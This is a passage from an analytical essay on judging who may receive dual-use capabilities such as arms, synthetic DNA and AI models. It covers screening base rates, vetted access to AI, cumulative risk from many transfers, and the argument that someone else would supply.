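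Estimates are much lower when the question is narrower. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but tests showed that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

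The 0.3 per cent median conceals a lot of disagreement. Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 30 generalist forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median was again 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of the 77 answered 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter answered 1 per cent or more. Even the middle half of the answers differ by a factor of up to 200.

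Knowing a lot about viruses didn't make people better at predicting what novices could do. The forecasters had also predicted the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The median virologist expected 40 per cent of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but 5.2 per cent did. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning this, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 9 raised it and 30 left it unchanged. Their answers also became more alike, but they had seen one another's forecasts by then, so the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

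These outbreak forecasts also include laboratory accidents, which have nothing to do with a recipient's intent. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* isolates deliberate attacks by modelling how many people have both the means and the intent. It estimates the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic at 0.15 per cent. This might rise to 1.0 per cent if AI enabled another tenth of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. The experts and forecasters who reviewed the model gave similar median estimates, again with high uncertainty.

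A supplier still has to convert a global risk into a risk per customer. Suppose, for simplicity, that the entire 0.3 per cent risk came from the million customers of one DNA company, and that an outbreak would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm would be $3,000 per customer per year, and supplying everyone would be worthwhile if the average customer's work were worth more than that. The figure would be $50 with an estimate of 0.005 per cent and $10,000 with an estimate of 1 per cent, so the company's decision could easily depend on which forecaster it believed.

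### What a check adds to the base rate

Checking applicants can help even when misuse is rare. Suppose again that one of 1,000 applicants is a misuser, and that a check flags 90 per cent of misusers and 5 per cent of legitimate applicants. On average it flags 0.9 misusers and 49.95 legitimate applicants, so a flagged applicant has a 0.9/50.85 chance of being the misuser, or about 1.8 per cent. The chance is low because legitimate applicants outnumber misusers by 999 to one, and even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. For an applicant who passes, the chance falls from 0.1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent.

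The break-even probability of misuse in this example is 0.25 per cent, so a supplier who balances harm against benefit will refuse the flagged applicants and supply the rest. This is worth 949 − 40 = 909 units, compared with 599 for supplying everyone. A supplier who refuses only when misuse is more likely than not will supply the flagged applicants too, so the check gains them nothing. A single flag would justify refusal under that rule only if the check wrongly flagged fewer than about one in 1,100 legitimate applicants.

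Balancing also has a drawback, since about 50 of the 51 people it refuses are honest. A second check on the refused applicants can clear most of them. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, an applicant who fails both has about a 24 per cent chance of being the misuser. One who fails the first and passes the second has a 0.19 per cent chance, just below break-even, so the supplier can serve about 47 of the 50 honest applicants. The errors probably won't be independent, though, because an honest researcher with no university post may fail every check for that reason.

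The result also changes with the base rate:

| Misusers among applicants | Chance that a flagged applicant is one | Chance that a passing applicant is one | Whom a balancing supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15.4% | 0.11% | Flagged applicants |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.01% | Flagged applicants |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.018% | 0.0001% | Nobody |

In the last row, even a flagged applicant poses less risk than an unchecked applicant in the middle row. The relevant base rate is the rate among applicants, which may be very different from the rate in the general public. A product useful only to specialists will attract mostly specialists, but it may also attract an unusually large share of people with bad intentions.

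Suppliers also don't know for certain how accurate the check is. They can measure false alarms by following up on flagged customers, but they can't directly count the misusers who passed, because those people don't report themselves. Test orders from somebody posing as a suspicious customer can provide some of this missing information, though real misusers may behave differently.

### Certificates, inspections and red flags

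In the arms trade, the usual first check is an end-user certificate. The buyer signs a document that names the user, the items and their purpose, and often promises not to pass the items on without the exporter's consent. Both an honest army and one that plans to break the promise will sign, so the signature alone hardly changes the probability of misuse. The exporter learns more if it confirms that the named official signed the certificate, or if the buyer refuses to sign. The certificate also gives the exporter a clear reason to stop later sales if the buyer breaks the promise.

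In 2012 a photograph from Syria showed a Swiss-made hand grenade. Investigators traced it to a delivery to the United Arab Emirates almost ten years earlier. The Emirates had given some of the grenades to Jordan, and from there they had apparently reached Syria. Switzerland tightened the declarations it asks buyers to sign and began sending inspectors to check on exported arms. In the United States, the State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks commercial arms sales before and after delivery, and the Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme monitors arms that the government itself sells or gives away.

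Officials choose many of these inspections because something about the sale looks doubtful, so the share with bad results is a poor estimate of how often ordinary exports are diverted. Inspectors are also better at finding out where equipment is than how it has been used. In 2018 Guatemala's government sent armoured jeeps, which the United States had donated to combat drug trafficking, past the American embassy in an apparent attempt at intimidation. An inspector who counted the jeeps that week would have found none missing. In 2022 the US Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon examine whether its monitoring gave reasonable assurance that recipients used equipment only for its intended purpose.

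Companies that export civilian goods with military uses handle too many orders for governments to inspect, so American rules require the exporters to look for red flags, such as a buyer who won't explain what a product is for or a product that doesn't fit the buyer's business. An exporter who notices one must ask further questions before going ahead. Under the regulations, an exporter who is aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, and officials may infer that awareness if the exporter deliberately avoided the facts. An "actual knowledge" standard gives exporters a reason not to investigate, and this rule partly removes it. The EU has applied a similar idea to surveillance technology since 2021. An exporter whose own checks show that a buyer intends to use such technology for repression must tell the authorities.

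Red flags work best when the buyer is careless or the goods are unusual. A laboratory that orders common equipment under its own name raises none, whatever its director intends.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A DNA company can use software to compare an ordered sequence with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the DNA. The match shows what the material could contribute to, but it is weak evidence of intent because vaccine developers work with the same pathogens as attackers would, so staff have to rely on the customer check to tell them apart. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that official criteria for a legitimate customer are often qualitative and open to interpretation, so two companies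 may treat the same customer differently.

Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and showed what the technology could do. US government guidance followed in 2010, but companies were free to ignore it. By late 2026 the legal position was as follows:

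| | Rule | Who must comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive policy of 5 November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 | Researchers with federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Loss of funding, and up to five years' ineligibility |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | None |
| European Union | Proposed law, which Hopkins expects the EU to adopt in 2027 | Every business that sells or makes synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5 per cent of annual global revenue |

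Under the American policy, suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. They must use screening software that the standards agency NIST has verified, and keep records for at least eight years. NTI considers the policy much stronger than the 2024 framework it replaced, which relied largely on suppliers to vouch for themselves. NIST will now send test orders to see what suppliers and their software catch, and the software's operators will report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI. Benchtop DNA machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use under NIST-approved conditions.

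The gap for privately funded buyers is large. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Two bills that would extend the duty to the whole market were still before Congress in November. 王 reports that the policy also covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back older ones but does not require them to. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money to carry it out.

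Screening is even less common in the rest of the world. Zakaria and colleagues cite data showing that only 69 of more than 700 known DNA suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without advertising it, but researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used. A supplier that skips the checks can also charge less and deliver faster. The American market partly offsets this advantage, because foreign companies must screen to sell to federally funded American customers. Hopkins suggests that rules covering the whole American market could reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

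Experts think screening helps, although the available estimate combines it with safeguards on AI models. In the Forecasting Research Institute study, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate dropped to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. If that is roughly right, the two measures together would remove nearly all of the extra risk from AI, even though neither can establish what a person intends.

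### Vetted access to AI models

AI companies have a hard time inferring a customer's intent from a request. A request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an intruder. A company that allows all such requests helps intruders, but blocking them all would also obstruct the people who would fix the flaws.

Some developers now relax their safeguards for users who prove who they are. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences could apply for a less restricted version of GPT-5. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives people who do defensive security work fuller use of its models if they verify their identity. Zakaria and colleagues describe an early-stage proposal for biology called "Know Your Scientist", which borrows from the rules that make banks verify their customers.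 It would shift attention from the content of a request to the person making it.

Verifying an applicant's name lets the developer confirm that they work where they claim to, and makes misuse riskier for them because the police could find them, but it isn't evidence of good intentions. A developer that hosts its model can also monitor each customer's use continuously, whereas an arms exporter can only visit a warehouse occasionally. If an approved customer's requests stop fitting their stated purpose, the developer can investigate or end their access.

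This monitoring intrudes on customers who may have good reasons for secrecy, such as unpublished research or a client's unpatched security flaw. Vetting also favours people with well-known employers. A skilled volunteer who maintains free software may do more good with a strong cybersecurity model than a large company would, but have far fewer documents to show. If developers count only the attackers they keep out, they will make the checks stricter than the benefits justify.

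### When intent changes, or nobody applies

Even a perfect check can establish a recipient's intent only at the time of the check. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighter jets to Iran in the 1970s, when the Shah was a close ally. After the 1979 revolution, the jets belonged to a hostile government, however accurately American officials had judged the Shah's intentions.

The risk can also build up slowly. Suppose an applicant who has passed the check keeps the capability for 20 years, and each year one honest recipient in 5,000 turns to misuse. The chance of misuse starts at 0.01 per cent, passes the break-even point after about 12 years and ends at about 0.4 per cent. A supplier should therefore be more cautious about capabilities that last, or keep some control over them. Iran's jets, for example, became harder to fly once the supply of American spare parts stopped. Such control is useful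 only if someone reassesses the recipient, and governments don't always have to. The Dutch Supreme Court, for instance, lets a minister reassess an old licence but doesn't require it.

A supplier that publishes a capability has no applicants to check and knows only the base rate of misuse. In the 1,000-applicant example, it therefore gets 599 units instead of the 909 it could have had with screening. If there are three misusers rather than one, publication causes a loss of 203 units, whereas screened supply is still worth about 827. Publication might still be better if it brings enough extra benefit, for example from people who would never have applied or who need to modify the capability in ways the supplier wouldn't permit. That extra benefit would have to exceed 310 units with one misuser and about 1,030 with three.

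Restricted sharing can be a compromise, but somebody has to run it, and the attempt to share the H5N1 methods selectively failed at that step. A supplier that wants to be able to share selectively should set up the vetting before it has something urgent to share.

### Who has to fill the gaps

Much about a recipient will remain unknown after every available check, and the four rules handle this differently. A supplier weighing risk against benefit must estimate what it does not know. No side formally has the burden of proof, but whoever makes the estimate largely controls the decision. An official who counts only documented risks will treat an unexamined buyer as safe. An honest supplier uses the base rate, with its full range, and asks whether more information could change the decision. In the 1,000-applicant example, the check improves the result by 310 units, so it is worth running if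 it costs less than that.

Under a fixed likelihood test, missing information favours supply, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to stop the transfer, often a campaign group or a foreign victim with no access to the buyer's records. A higher threshold makes that burden heavier. Placing the burden there is tolerable for an arms sale to an army whose conduct journalists and UN investigators have documented for years. It makes much less sense for a new customer of a DNA company, because nobody outside the company has any reason to gather evidence about that customer.

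Strong versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on the applicant, but no applicant can prove that they will never misuse something. A workable precautionary rule therefore requires evidence that an honest applicant can provide and that is hard to fake, such as an employer's confirmation of the project. It also needs an appeals process, because honest applicants will sometimes lack the required documents.

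The marginal risk rule requires more information than the other rules because it also requires a baseline. It doesn't specify who must supply that baseline, and American policy has differed on this. An exporter that claims foreign availability must provide evidence for it, so a missing baseline counts against the exporter. The Commerce Department's 2024 report on open AI models instead treated a lack of evidence as a reason not to restrict them yet.

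## How many small transfers add up

Every check on recipients leaves some chance of misuse, and a supplier with many customers takes that chance many times. In the earlier example, exactly one of 1,000 applicants was a misuser. Suppose instead that each applicant independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being one. The chance that all 1,000 are legitimate is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one is a misuser is about 63 per cent.

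An official who judges each application separately never sees that 63 per cent, because the thousandth applicant is just as safe as the first and will pass any test the first passed.

### When the total matters

| Transfers | Chance of at least one misuse | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | +0.6 |
| 100 | 9.5% | +60 |
| 693 | 50% | +415 |
| 1,000 | 63% | +599 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | +2,995 |

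A supplier that stopped once its programme was more likely than not to lead to a misuse would stop at the 693rd transfer. But each further transfer would still add 0.599 units of expected value. A supplier that weighs harm against benefit therefore learns nothing new from the cumulative probability of misuse, provided that it has estimated each transfer correctly. If the misuse rate were above the break-even point, the supplier should refuse the first applicant.

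The total can still change the decision if the supplier's rule or the harm itself isn't additive, or if one error affects every transfer.

A rule that refuses transfers above a set likelihood of misuse can give different results depending on whether the transfers are assessed separately or together. Suppose two shipments go to different armies, each with an independent 40 per cent chance of misuse. An official who refuses only above 50 per cent will approve both. If the exporter puts them in one application, the chance of at least one misuse is 64 per cent, and the same official must refuse. The official could avoid this by deciding on each shipment separately, even when they share a form, but the supplier of a published method or model can't choose which readers receive it.

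Ignoring small risks leads to a similar problem. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who disregard any chance of one in a million or less, even though many reactor components each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. With 100 reactors and 1,000 such components in each, they would run that risk 100,000 times a day and could expect a catastrophe about every ten days. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, likewise note that if drinking water contained hundreds of chemicals, it would be little comfort that no single one posed a cancer risk above one in 10 million a year.

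Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that a rule of ignoring sufficiently small risks either leads people to ignore even certain death or can't be used by people with ordinary abilities and information. Someone certain to die today has only a tiny chance of dying in any particular second. Similarly, a supplier could make a dangerous order look negligible by dividing it into enough small ones.

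Harm isn't additive when the recipient needs a certain quantity before it can do anything serious. A militia may be able to hold a town with 10,000 rifles but not with ten. Someone who orders a virus's genome in short pieces from several companies gets little from them until the set is complete. The official who approves the last piece should consider what the recipient already has, because the expected harm of that piece is far greater than if it had come first.

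### One error behind every transfer

The supplier's estimate of 0.1 per cent could be a weighted average of two possibilities. There may be a 90 per cent chance that the supplier's checks work well, so that only 0.01 per cent of recipients are misusers, and a 10 per cent chance that attackers have found a flaw in the checks, so that 0.91 per cent are.

| | Checks work | Checks have a flaw | Average |
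|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 90% | 10% | |
| Misuse rate | 0.01% | 0.91% | 0.1% |
| Expected misuses among 1,000 recipients | 0.1 | 9.1 | 1 |
| Expected net value | +960 | −2,649 | +599 |

Each application looks the same as before, and the programme's average value is still 599 units, but misuses now tend to occur together. The chance of nine or more rises from roughly one in a million to more than 5 per cent. The chance of at least one falls from 63 per cent to about 19 per cent, so the programme would seem safer to someone who looked only at that figure.

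A supplier that cares only about the average will still go ahead. It should hesitate if nine misuses would do more than nine times the harm of one, for instance because hospitals could cope with one outbreak but not several at once. It should also ask whether it could discover the flaw in time to act.

### Stopping in time

Now suppose the supplier serves one applicant at a time, learns of any misuse before serving the next, and stops permanently after the first misuse. If the checks have a flaw, the first misuse comes after about 110 transfers on average, and the expected loss falls from 2,649 units to about 291. If the checks work, the supplier will sometimes stop because of bad luck, which lowers the expected value from 960 units to about 914. Overall, the programme's expected value rises from 599 units to about 793, even though the supplier knows no more about any individual applicant.

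A more careful supplier would also consider when the first misuse happened. If the tenth applicant was the first to misuse the capability, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the checks have a flaw, so the supplier should stop. If it was the 900th applicant, the long run of clean transfers lowers that chance to about 0.3 per cent, and stopping would be a mistake.

A warning of misuse is less useful if it arrives late. A supplier that served another 500 applicants before hearing of the first misuse would end up with about 692 units. For arms, the delay can be much longer. It took almost ten years for a photograph to reveal that the Emirates had passed on Swiss grenades.

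A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this option. It makes one decision for all recipients, so in this example it gets 599 units on average and faces the full 10 per cent risk of losing 2,649. The most likely errors also affect every copy. The developer may have underestimated what the model can do, or somebody may discover a cheap way to remove its safeguards. The same errors would affect all the customers of a company that hosts its model, but the company can correct them for everyone at once.

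Developers can recover part of the advantage by offering hosted access first and publishing the weights later. The hosted period reveals only the kinds of misuse that people attempt on a service they know the developer can monitor. Immediate publication could still be better, but in this example it would have to bring at least 194 units of extra benefit to make up for the lost chance to stop.

### What one small contribution does

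In each misuse considered so far, one recipient has done all the harm. But a missile contains parts from many companies, and no single part seems to matter. To decide whether to supply such a part, a company must know how much of the missile's harm to attribute to that part. Philosophers have long disagreed about this.

In one of Parfit's examples, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by too little for anyone to notice. Together, they cause severe pain. Parfit thinks each of them acts just as wrongly as someone who tortures one victim alone. His preferred explanation is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

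Parfit rejects the simpler method of dividing the total equally. If four people are enough to rescue a hundred trapped miners and a fifth joins them, the fifth person's equal share is 20 lives. But the miners would have survived without the fifth person, who should save ten people elsewhere instead. Equal shares would mislead a parts supplier too, because its share of a missile may be very different from what its refusal would achieve. In a draft paper, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) later changed his mind about sets of acts and argued that nobody ever needs to appeal to them.

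Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, also thinks that the effects of individual acts are enough. His main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold about 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each customer has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer on a factory farm. The expected effect of a purchase is therefore that one more chicken suffers, the same as if the butcher ordered a replacement after every sale. The customer doesn't need to know the size of the crate, because a larger crate makes the chance smaller and the effect larger in the same proportion.

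Kagan explains that, strictly, the day's total determines whether any one purchase makes a difference. If the shop sells exactly 50 chickens, any one customer could have prevented an order by staying away, but if it sells 67, no single customer could have. Kagan accepts that a customer who somehow knew the total would be 67 could buy a chicken without causing any suffering.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that people often do know something of this kind. He imagines a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if sales went above 18,000. Sales are almost certain to stay well below 18,000, so the expected effect of one more sale on production is practically zero, even though the average effect might suggest that each sale leads to one more shirt. Budolfson also argues that the slack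 at every stage of real supply chains can absorb the effect of one customer's choice before it reaches the producer.

Budolfson is right that a supplier can't assume its contribution has the average effect. But the shirts in his example fall apart after a month, whereas electronic parts keep for years. If a weapons factory has a large stock of a chip, refusing to sell it another box may only make the stock run out sooner. That makes no difference if the war ends first, but it could make a large difference if the war goes on.

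The true effect may also be greater than the average. Suppose a missile needs 200 imported parts and does 400 units of harm, while each part would do 1 unit of good in civilian use. The probability of diversion at which a supplier should refuse to sell one part depends on the state of the factory's stocks:

| Situation at the weapons factory | Harm that one more part adds | Break-even probability |
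|---|---|---|
| It has more of this part than it can ever use | 0 | None; supply is always worthwhile |
| The part has the average effect | 2 units | 33% |
| It has everything else and lacks only this part | 400 units | 0.25% |

A seller rarely knows which row applies, so the 33 per cent in the middle row could be much too lenient for a scarce chip and too strict for a common one.

Kagan's argument about triggers doesn't obviously cover Parfit's torturers, since no single switch seems to trigger anything. Kagan replies that cases where no switch makes a difference are impossible. If the victim, asked whether he is in pain, says "no" with all the switches off and "yes" with all of them on, his answer must change somewhere in between, so at least one switch makes a noticeable difference. According to Gunnemyr's *Making a vague difference* (2024), Julia Nefsky has exposed serious shortcomings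 in this argument but hasn't shown that its conclusion is false.

Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, argues that some acts have no chance of making a difference but can still help to bring about a result. Many voters think of their vote this way and don't imagine that it will decide the election. Nefsky also argues that the resulting duty applies to a person's choices over time, so people should avoid contributing to climate change often enough, but not necessarily every time.

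Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, supports this with an example of two drivers. Ms Lavish drives a large SUV for fun most Sundays and often flies away on holiday. Ms Green lives very frugally but occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If one trip by each produces the same emissions and the same enjoyment, then judged by expected value, either both trips are wrong or neither is. Nefsky finds both results implausible, because what is wrong is Lavish's way of life.

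A duty to refuse doubtful orders often enough is useful for judging companies. Suppose one distributor ships a single doubtful box after careful checks, and another ships such boxes every week. A given box from either could pose the same risk, but only the second distributor is running its business badly. The duty is less useful for deciding whether to ship a particular box, because it doesn't determine which orders to refuse.

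The dispute matters much less for governments. A licensing authority sets a policy for thousands of shipments, so it can compare what would happen if it allowed them all with what would happen if it stopped them all. That comparison doesn't depend on whether any single shipment would have made a difference. A large manufacturer that sets terms for all its distributors is in nearly the same position.

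### Western electronics in Russian weapons

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, researchers took apart some of the Russian equipment left on the battlefield. *Silicon Lifeline*, a report by Byrne, Somerville and colleagues published that August by the British defence think tank RUSI, examined 27 modern systems, including cruise missiles, communications systems and electronic warfare equipment. These contained at least 450 different foreign-made electronic components, of which 317 appeared to come from American companies (Euromaidan Press, *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine*, 2022). Two of those companies, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments, made nearly a quarter of the Western components (HeraldLIVE, *Russian weapons in Ukraine are powered by hundreds of Western parts*, 2022). The non-American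 components came from countries including Japan, South Korea, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands.

These counts cover types of component, not the number Russia bought. They also don't show that a manufacturer sold anything to a Russian weapons factory. A chip may have passed through several distributors, and it may have reached Russia years before the war.

Many of the components were too ordinary to need an export licence, so no official assessed the risk of supplying them. RUSI's *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022), which reproduces part of a Reuters article, notes that microwaves and other household goods contain many of the same parts, and that export controls did not cover them. Almost any single shipment would have passed an assessment anyway, because nearly all buyers of microwave parts use them to make microwaves.

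Together, though, the parts were important. RUSI's *Silicon Lifeline* (2022) quotes Gary Somerville, a co-author, as saying that Russia did not appear able to make many of the critical ones at the same level of sophistication and in sufficient numbers. The report concludes that the right policies could make the damage to Russia's military capability permanent.

Western governments had already begun to restrict whole categories of goods rather than assess each sale. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan then drew up a shared list of the items Russia most needed for its weapons, which had grown to 50 customs codes by 2024. This approach directly addresses the problem of small shipments adding up, because an exporter can't sell a restricted chip by showing that one box is probably harmless.

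The controls only partly worked. In January 2024 the KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, estimated that Russia's imports of goods on the battlefield list in the first ten months of 2023 were about 10 per cent below their pre-invasion level, and that imports of a broader group of critical components were about 29 per cent below. Many shipments went through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the Emirates.

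Those figures measure value, and prices rose, so they understate the fall in quantity. In 2025 the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that Chinese exporters' prices for controlled goods rose 87 per cent on sales to Russia between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent on sales to other countries. The controls had in effect become a heavy tax. But electronics are only part of the cost of a missile, and an army at war will usually outbid civilian manufacturers, so civilian buyers in Russia may have borne much of the shortage.

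The parts were still reaching Russia in late 2025. President Zelensky said that the 549 drones and missiles Russia launched at Ukraine on one night that October contained more than 100,000 foreign-made parts, or nearly 190 in each. The total is presumably an estimate based on the known contents of each type of weapon, as nobody could have counted so many parts in the wreckage. Even so, Russia could plainly still build such weapons in large numbers more than three years after the controls began. The hope of permanent damage was too optimistic, at least for the policies that governments adopted. But the controls may still have limited how many weapons Russia built or made them much more expensive.

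### Limiting the total

A supplier can control repeated risk by setting a limit for the whole programme and dividing it among the transfers. Aviation regulators divide risk this way for airliners. They aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems in 10 million flying hours, assumed that about 100 different faults could cause one, and so allowed each fault a chance of at most one in a billion per flying hour.

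A supplier that caps its total chance of any misuse at 5 per cent could serve 51 applicants at 0.1 per cent each, or about 500 if a check had reduced the risk to 0.01 per cent each. The cap makes good checks more valuable, but stopping after 51 unchecked applicants leaves the supplier with about 31 units of expected value instead of 599. A cap like this therefore suits capabilities for which even one misuse would be intolerable, and makes little sense for the 400-unit harm in the example. It also depends on accurate estimates, since 51 applicants carry about a 40 per cent chance of misuse if the true rate is ten times the estimate. If ten competing suppliers each set a 5 per cent cap, the total risk is far higher than any of them intended.

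A supplier can set a quantity cap without estimating the probability of misuse, and an inspector can check it by counting. Caps suit goods that do more damage in larger numbers, such as rifles or chips. The cap should depend on how much harm a given quantity could do, but the American limit on H200 sales to China rises with American purchases instead. A cap on one exporter also achieves little if the recipient can collect small amounts from many others. A cap is useless for a published method or a model's weights, because the recipient can make more copies from one.

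Since 1996, one aim of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, has been to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons. Members tell one another about their deliveries of major weapons to countries outside the group, and the group's guidance encourages exporters to ask whether a buyer's orders exceed its likely needs. That is the right question when each sale looks harmless but the resulting stockpile looks dangerous. However, each government still makes its own licensing decisions, and members report deliveries only after they happen. The group also works by consensus, which has let Russia, a founding member, block changes to the shared control lists. The reporting system was designed around tanks and missiles, so it gives little warning of a build-up of microwave chips.

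Governments could also review general licences as a whole, such as the Dutch one for F-35 parts, because an error in the original decision affects every delivery. They could require a new assessment after a set time, after a set quantity, or as soon as there was good evidence that a recipient had diverted or misused something. The reviewer would consider everything delivered so far rather than just the latest delivery. This is the closest a licensing authority can come to acting like the supplier in the example who stops after the first misuse, and it burdens honest recipients much less than a permanent limit.

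### How the four rules handle totals

Weighing risk against benefit is the easiest rule to extend to many transfers, because a supplier can add up their expected values. The supplier mainly needs to consider what the recipient already has, whether one mistake could affect every transfer, and how valuable it is to be able to stop. Being able to stop is a benefit of supplying in stages, and a supplier that compares only full release with full refusal will miss it.

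A likelihood test needs more revision. It may never lead to a refusal if officials apply it to each shipment separately, but it would eventually rule out any programme with no end date, because even a tiny risk becomes likely if the supplier takes it often enough. Lawmakers would have to specify a period, a quantity or a recipient. They could, for example, require officials to assess whether a year's deliveries to one army would more likely than not contribute to a serious violation. Canada's focus on the "specific good" in an application makes this difficult. But its law and the Arms Trade Treaty also require officials to consider whether an export would undermine peace and security, and they can hardly judge that without looking at the buyer's existing arsenal.

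A risk budget is a natural way to set the safety target that Steel's version of the precautionary principle requires. The supplier would then choose the least burdensome measure that keeps the whole programme within the budget. Precaution also gives a good reason to supply in stages when an error would affect every recipient, even if no applicant looks dangerous.

Judging each release by its marginal risk can miss the cumulative increase, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. For example, a developer might refuse to publish any model that would raise an attacker's chance of success by more than one percentage point. If it publishes ten models over three years, and each adds 0.9 points to what its earlier models made possible, the attacker's chance rises by nine points without the developer ever breaking its rule. The developer can avoid this by measuring every release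 against what was available on a fixed date and applying the one-point limit to the whole series.

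## Whether it matters that someone else would supply

In 2019, US lawmakers voted to suspend arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, the Trump administration objected that if the United States didn't sell them arms, someone else would. Suppliers of almost any dual-use capability can make a similar argument. It justifies supply only if four premises are true:

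1. If the supplier refuses, the recipient will get the capability from someone else.
2. The replacement will arrive as soon, work as well and cost as little.
3. Refusing will not affect what other suppliers do.
4. Supplying is permissible if it leaves nobody worse off than refusing would.

The first three premises are factual and can be partly true. If the replacement arrives two years later or works half as well, refusal achieves something, though less than the supplier might hope. The fourth is a moral claim, which could be false even if the supplier has all its facts right.

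### Benefits shrink along with harms

As with marginal risk, a supplier that makes this argument has to discount the benefits of supply as well as the harm. The table shows how the 1,000-applicant example changes if some applicants have an 80 per cent chance of finding an equally good supplier.

| Who could go elsewhere | Good added per legitimate user | Harm added per misuser | Break-even probability | Net value of supplying all 1,000 |
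|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 400 | 0.25% | +599 |
| Everybody | 0.2 | 80 | 0.25% | +120 |
| Only misusers | 1 | 80 | 1.2% | +919 |
| Only legitimate users | 0.2 | 400 | 0.05% | −200 |

If every applicant could go to another supplier, the decision matters less, but the break-even probability stays the same. A supplier that should have refused a doubtful applicant should therefore still refuse, however many competitors it has.

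Misusers of AI models may find it easier to switch models than legitimate users do, since a criminal can download any model with weak safeguards, while a hospital may have to avoid some developers for legal or security reasons. The opposite would be true of synthetic DNA if nearly all suppliers screened their orders, because a university could buy from any supplier but an attacker would have to find one that didn't screen. At present, few suppliers visibly screen, so an attacker has plenty of choice.

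If every recipient could get exactly the same thing elsewhere, the argument would also remove the best reasons for supplying. A government couldn't defend an arms sale by saying that a threatened ally needs the weapons, because the ally would have them anyway. The only gains left would be the seller's own, such as profit.

### How easily arms buyers switch

The Stimson Center's *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* (2023) explains that how hard it is to switch suppliers depends heavily on the weapon. Many countries make rifles of similar quality, but few make advanced fighter aircraft. A country that changes its aircraft supplier needs new spare parts, training and maintenance, and may lose the old supplier's help in keeping its existing fleet flying. If American grants or loans paid for the old aircraft, it must also find another way to pay for the new ones. A complete embargo may force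 the country to either switch or change its behaviour, but a narrow suspension will often harm it less than switching would.

The Stimson Center also points out that two common defences of arms sales conflict. Officials say that sales give the United States influence over buyers, and that buyers would easily replace American weapons. But a supplier has little influence over a customer who can easily replace it.

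The political philosopher James Christensen, in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, sets out a stronger version of the argument, in which a liberal democracy should sell to an oppressive regime because the alternative supplier would be Russia or China. The democracy might be a better influence on the regime, it would deprive a rival of revenue, and its arms industry could invest the profits in weapons for its own forces. Christensen gives three replies:

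- An extra seller pushes prices down, so the regime can afford more weapons.
- Some weapons, especially American ones, are better than any substitute.
- A government that sells to the regime can't persuade other governments to stop, or punish them for selling.

Christensen concedes that competition also reduces what Russia or China earns, which weakens the reply about prices. The point about quality is easier to check, for example with armed drones. For years the United States was very reluctant to export large ones, partly because of an international agreement on missile technology. Jordan, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates all bought Chinese drones instead. In a later statistical study, Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann found that China's entry into the market had made non-democracies more likely to acquire armed drones.

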